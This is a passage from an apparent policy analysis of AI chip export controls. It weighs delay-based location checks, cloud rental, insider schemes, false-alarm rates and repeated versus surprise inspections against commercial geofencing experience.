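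Delay checks suit chips better than the uses researchers first had in mind. The abstract for an early design by Abdou and colleagues lists media licensing and online gambling among its purposes (Schneier (2016), in *Determining Physical Location on the Internet*). A chip in a data centre has a fast, steady connection, while a bettor may be on a slow mobile connection two miles from a state line. The chip can also prove its identity, which the bettor's browser could not.

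Researchers have tested delay checks mostly on machines whose owners were not trying to beat them. Commercial geofencing has a much longer record, in which VPN firms found household IP addresses to use after streaming services blocked their ordinary ones. Smugglers will likewise keep trying after their first attempts fail.

### Remote use

Laptop farms are the closest commercial parallel to renting chips abroad, because in both cases the hardware is where it should be. Hoefer's example is a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

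Remote use is harder to spot with chips than with laptops. Amazon caught one remote worker by the delay in their keystrokes, but a cloud company expects its customers to be far away, so a long delay would not be suspicious. Training a large model also takes weeks and needs few messages from the customer. Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with their data on hard drives, so they did not have to send it over the internet.

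Not every Chinese connection is a violation. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform to spread. But BIS's November rule is aimed only at Chinese companies that rent American chips to train models, not at, for example, a Brazilian company that runs a Chinese model on a rented American chip.

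This lesson therefore carries over almost completely, and a chip regulator needs to check cloud customers as well as chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer. They rate these audits as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive, whereas they rate delay checks as high in effectiveness and not invasive. If location checks make smuggling harder, more of the demand will probably move to rented chips, whose use those checks cannot control.

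### Insiders

Help from insiders is at least as dangerous for chips as for commercial services. Exodus stood to earn only small trading fees when its support staff recommended VPNs to users in Iran. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that two of the manufacturer's managers arranged billions of dollars in orders. With sales that large at stake, requiring another signed form is unlikely to deter a manager who is willing to do this.

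A signed reply from a chip removes some of an insider's opportunities to deceive an inspector, because a dummy server cannot produce one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening quickly by serial number, then using a signed reply from a powered-on chip to verify its identity. An inspector could do this during a visit without trusting the staff's paperwork.

The signature does not help if nobody follows up on the results, just as nobody at TradeStation followed up on its missing alerts for months. FTI Consulting describes the gap in sanctions compliance as an organisational problem, because most companies already have the data and the tools. A chipmaker could have the same problem if its sales department depends on a customer whose chips have stopped reporting.

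Commerce could reduce the risk of insider schemes by having failed checks reported automatically to BIS and the seller at the same time. Smugglers could still bribe an official, but they would need help in both organisations. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act leaves such reports to BIS optional, and the company statements it allows would rely on the people an insider scheme would involve.

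### Buyers who go elsewhere

A gambler blocked by a licensed site can open an unlicensed one within minutes and may not need a VPN. Buyers of AI chips have worse alternatives. Customers in China have reportedly paid 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for smuggled Nvidia chips, and they would be unlikely to do that if Chinese chips served them equally well. Strong checks on chips should therefore drive fewer customers to alternatives than strong checks on betting do.

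The comparison may become less favourable as Chinese chips improve. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that America's decision to sell the Nvidia H200 to China helps Chinese companies train models in the short term, but they see no sign that it has changed China's effort to build its own chips and software. If legal sales did not slow that effort, location checks are unlikely to be driving it. Chatham House points to smaller models, which do not need the most advanced chips, as another alternative to controlled chips.

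The Chinese government also influences where buyers go. In summer 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" and claimed that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips (Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies building in either. China made this complaint when no American law required location checks, but such a requirement would make it more convincing to buyers in other countries.

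*Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. If the report is right, Beijing's import policy can hold up more chips than the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in two years, and the effect of an American location check would be hard to separate from the effect of that policy.

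Smugglers can also switch to sellers and buyers who face fewer checks. Nvidia's new monitoring requirement covers overseas companies that rent out chips. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that over 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A requirement for cloud companies would not have covered that buyer. This kind of switching is therefore a more immediate concern than a switch to Chinese chips, and a check on every exported chip would reduce it.

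### False alarms and scale

In *Reduce OFAC Sanctions Risks with Location Intelligence*, GeoComply claims more than 400 million installed devices and nine billion transactions a year, although its paper on the Chip Security Act gives a figure of over 200 million devices. Both device counts are far larger than the number of exported AI chips. A regulator could check each chip much more closely than a bookmaker checks a phone, because one chip may cost $34,000.

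If there are 500,000 chips abroad, a check that detects 90% of the diverted ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest could still produce thousands of false alarms.

| Share of chips diverted | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (10,000 chips) | 9,000 | 4,900 | 65% |
| 0.1% (500 chips) | 450 | 4,995 | 8% |

The check is equally accurate in both rows, but investigators find a smuggled chip behind about two flags in three when diversion is common and about one in twelve when it is rare. A successful control's flags would therefore become less reliable as smuggling declined. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained", and 5,000 false flags could occupy much of its staff. Hoefer likewise expects honest companies to spend time and money on false alarms while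 sophisticated smugglers carry on.

Investigators can improve these odds by grouping flags by site, as the FBI did with the laptops sent to Chapman's house. A data centre with 2,000 honest chips would produce about 20 false flags, and chance would rarely push the count above 35. If its owner had diverted 200 of the chips, the check would raise about 198 flags, 180 true and 18 false. Investigators could start with that site before turning to the scattered cases.

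This works only if false alarms are independent. A cut cable could stop all 2,000 legitimate chips from replying at once. They should start replying again after the repair, whereas smuggled chips would stay silent or reply from somewhere else, so a short waiting period would remove many of these false alarms. A careful smuggler could also divert a few chips from each of many sites, but would need accomplices at all of them.

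It is also harder to fake extra chips than extra customers. Two devices in Preston appeared to be more than 250, but an owner cannot reset a chip to pass it off as a different one if the maker recorded its key at the factory. To benefit from this, BIS would need a complete register of chips and their owners, which the Chip Security Act does not require. With that register, the difficulty of faking extra chips would be the only thing that makes chips clearly easier to police than bettors or viewers.

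### Repeated checks

Repetition can make a weak check effective. If BIS ran a check every week that had a 5% chance of catching an evader, and each result were independent, the evader's chance of passing all 52 checks in a year would be 0.95⁵², or about 7%. The chance of being caught would be about 93%, far above both chip dealers' thresholds and just above the 90% threshold for an evader with nothing to lose.

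Independence between checks is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that 95% of smugglers have a method that always works and the other 5% have one that always fails. The first weekly check would again catch 5%, but the next 51 would catch nobody. A copied key would produce this pattern, because a decoy that passes in January will also pass in June. Advance notice can have a similar effect on audits, which supports Rehman's argument for random audits.

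Commercial services partly counter workarounds by changing their checks, as GeoComply does with its VPN list, so a workaround might fail within days. Software built into a chip will probably change more slowly, especially if the owner has to install the updates. Chipmakers could still vary the challenges that landmark servers send, or add a fingerprint test once such a test works on large numbers of chips.

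Adding a different kind of check can help more than repeating one that has been beaten. If a smuggler's method has a 95% chance of permanently defeating the weekly ping, and a surprise inspection has an independent 30% chance (an invented figure) of exposing the scheme, the chance that at least one of them catches it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.70, or about 34%. The inspection adds much more than another year of pings would, because a decoy that signs correctly can keep passing the pings, but an inspector can still find that the real chip is missing from its rack.

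Both methods start from chips and sites that somebody has declared. Avellar and Grunewald describe how international nuclear inspectors once relied heavily on routine visits to facilities, which contributed to their failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The inspectors later used a much wider range of information about each country. For chips, that could include customs records, tips and advertisements by dealers in China, which might lead investigators to unregistered chips.
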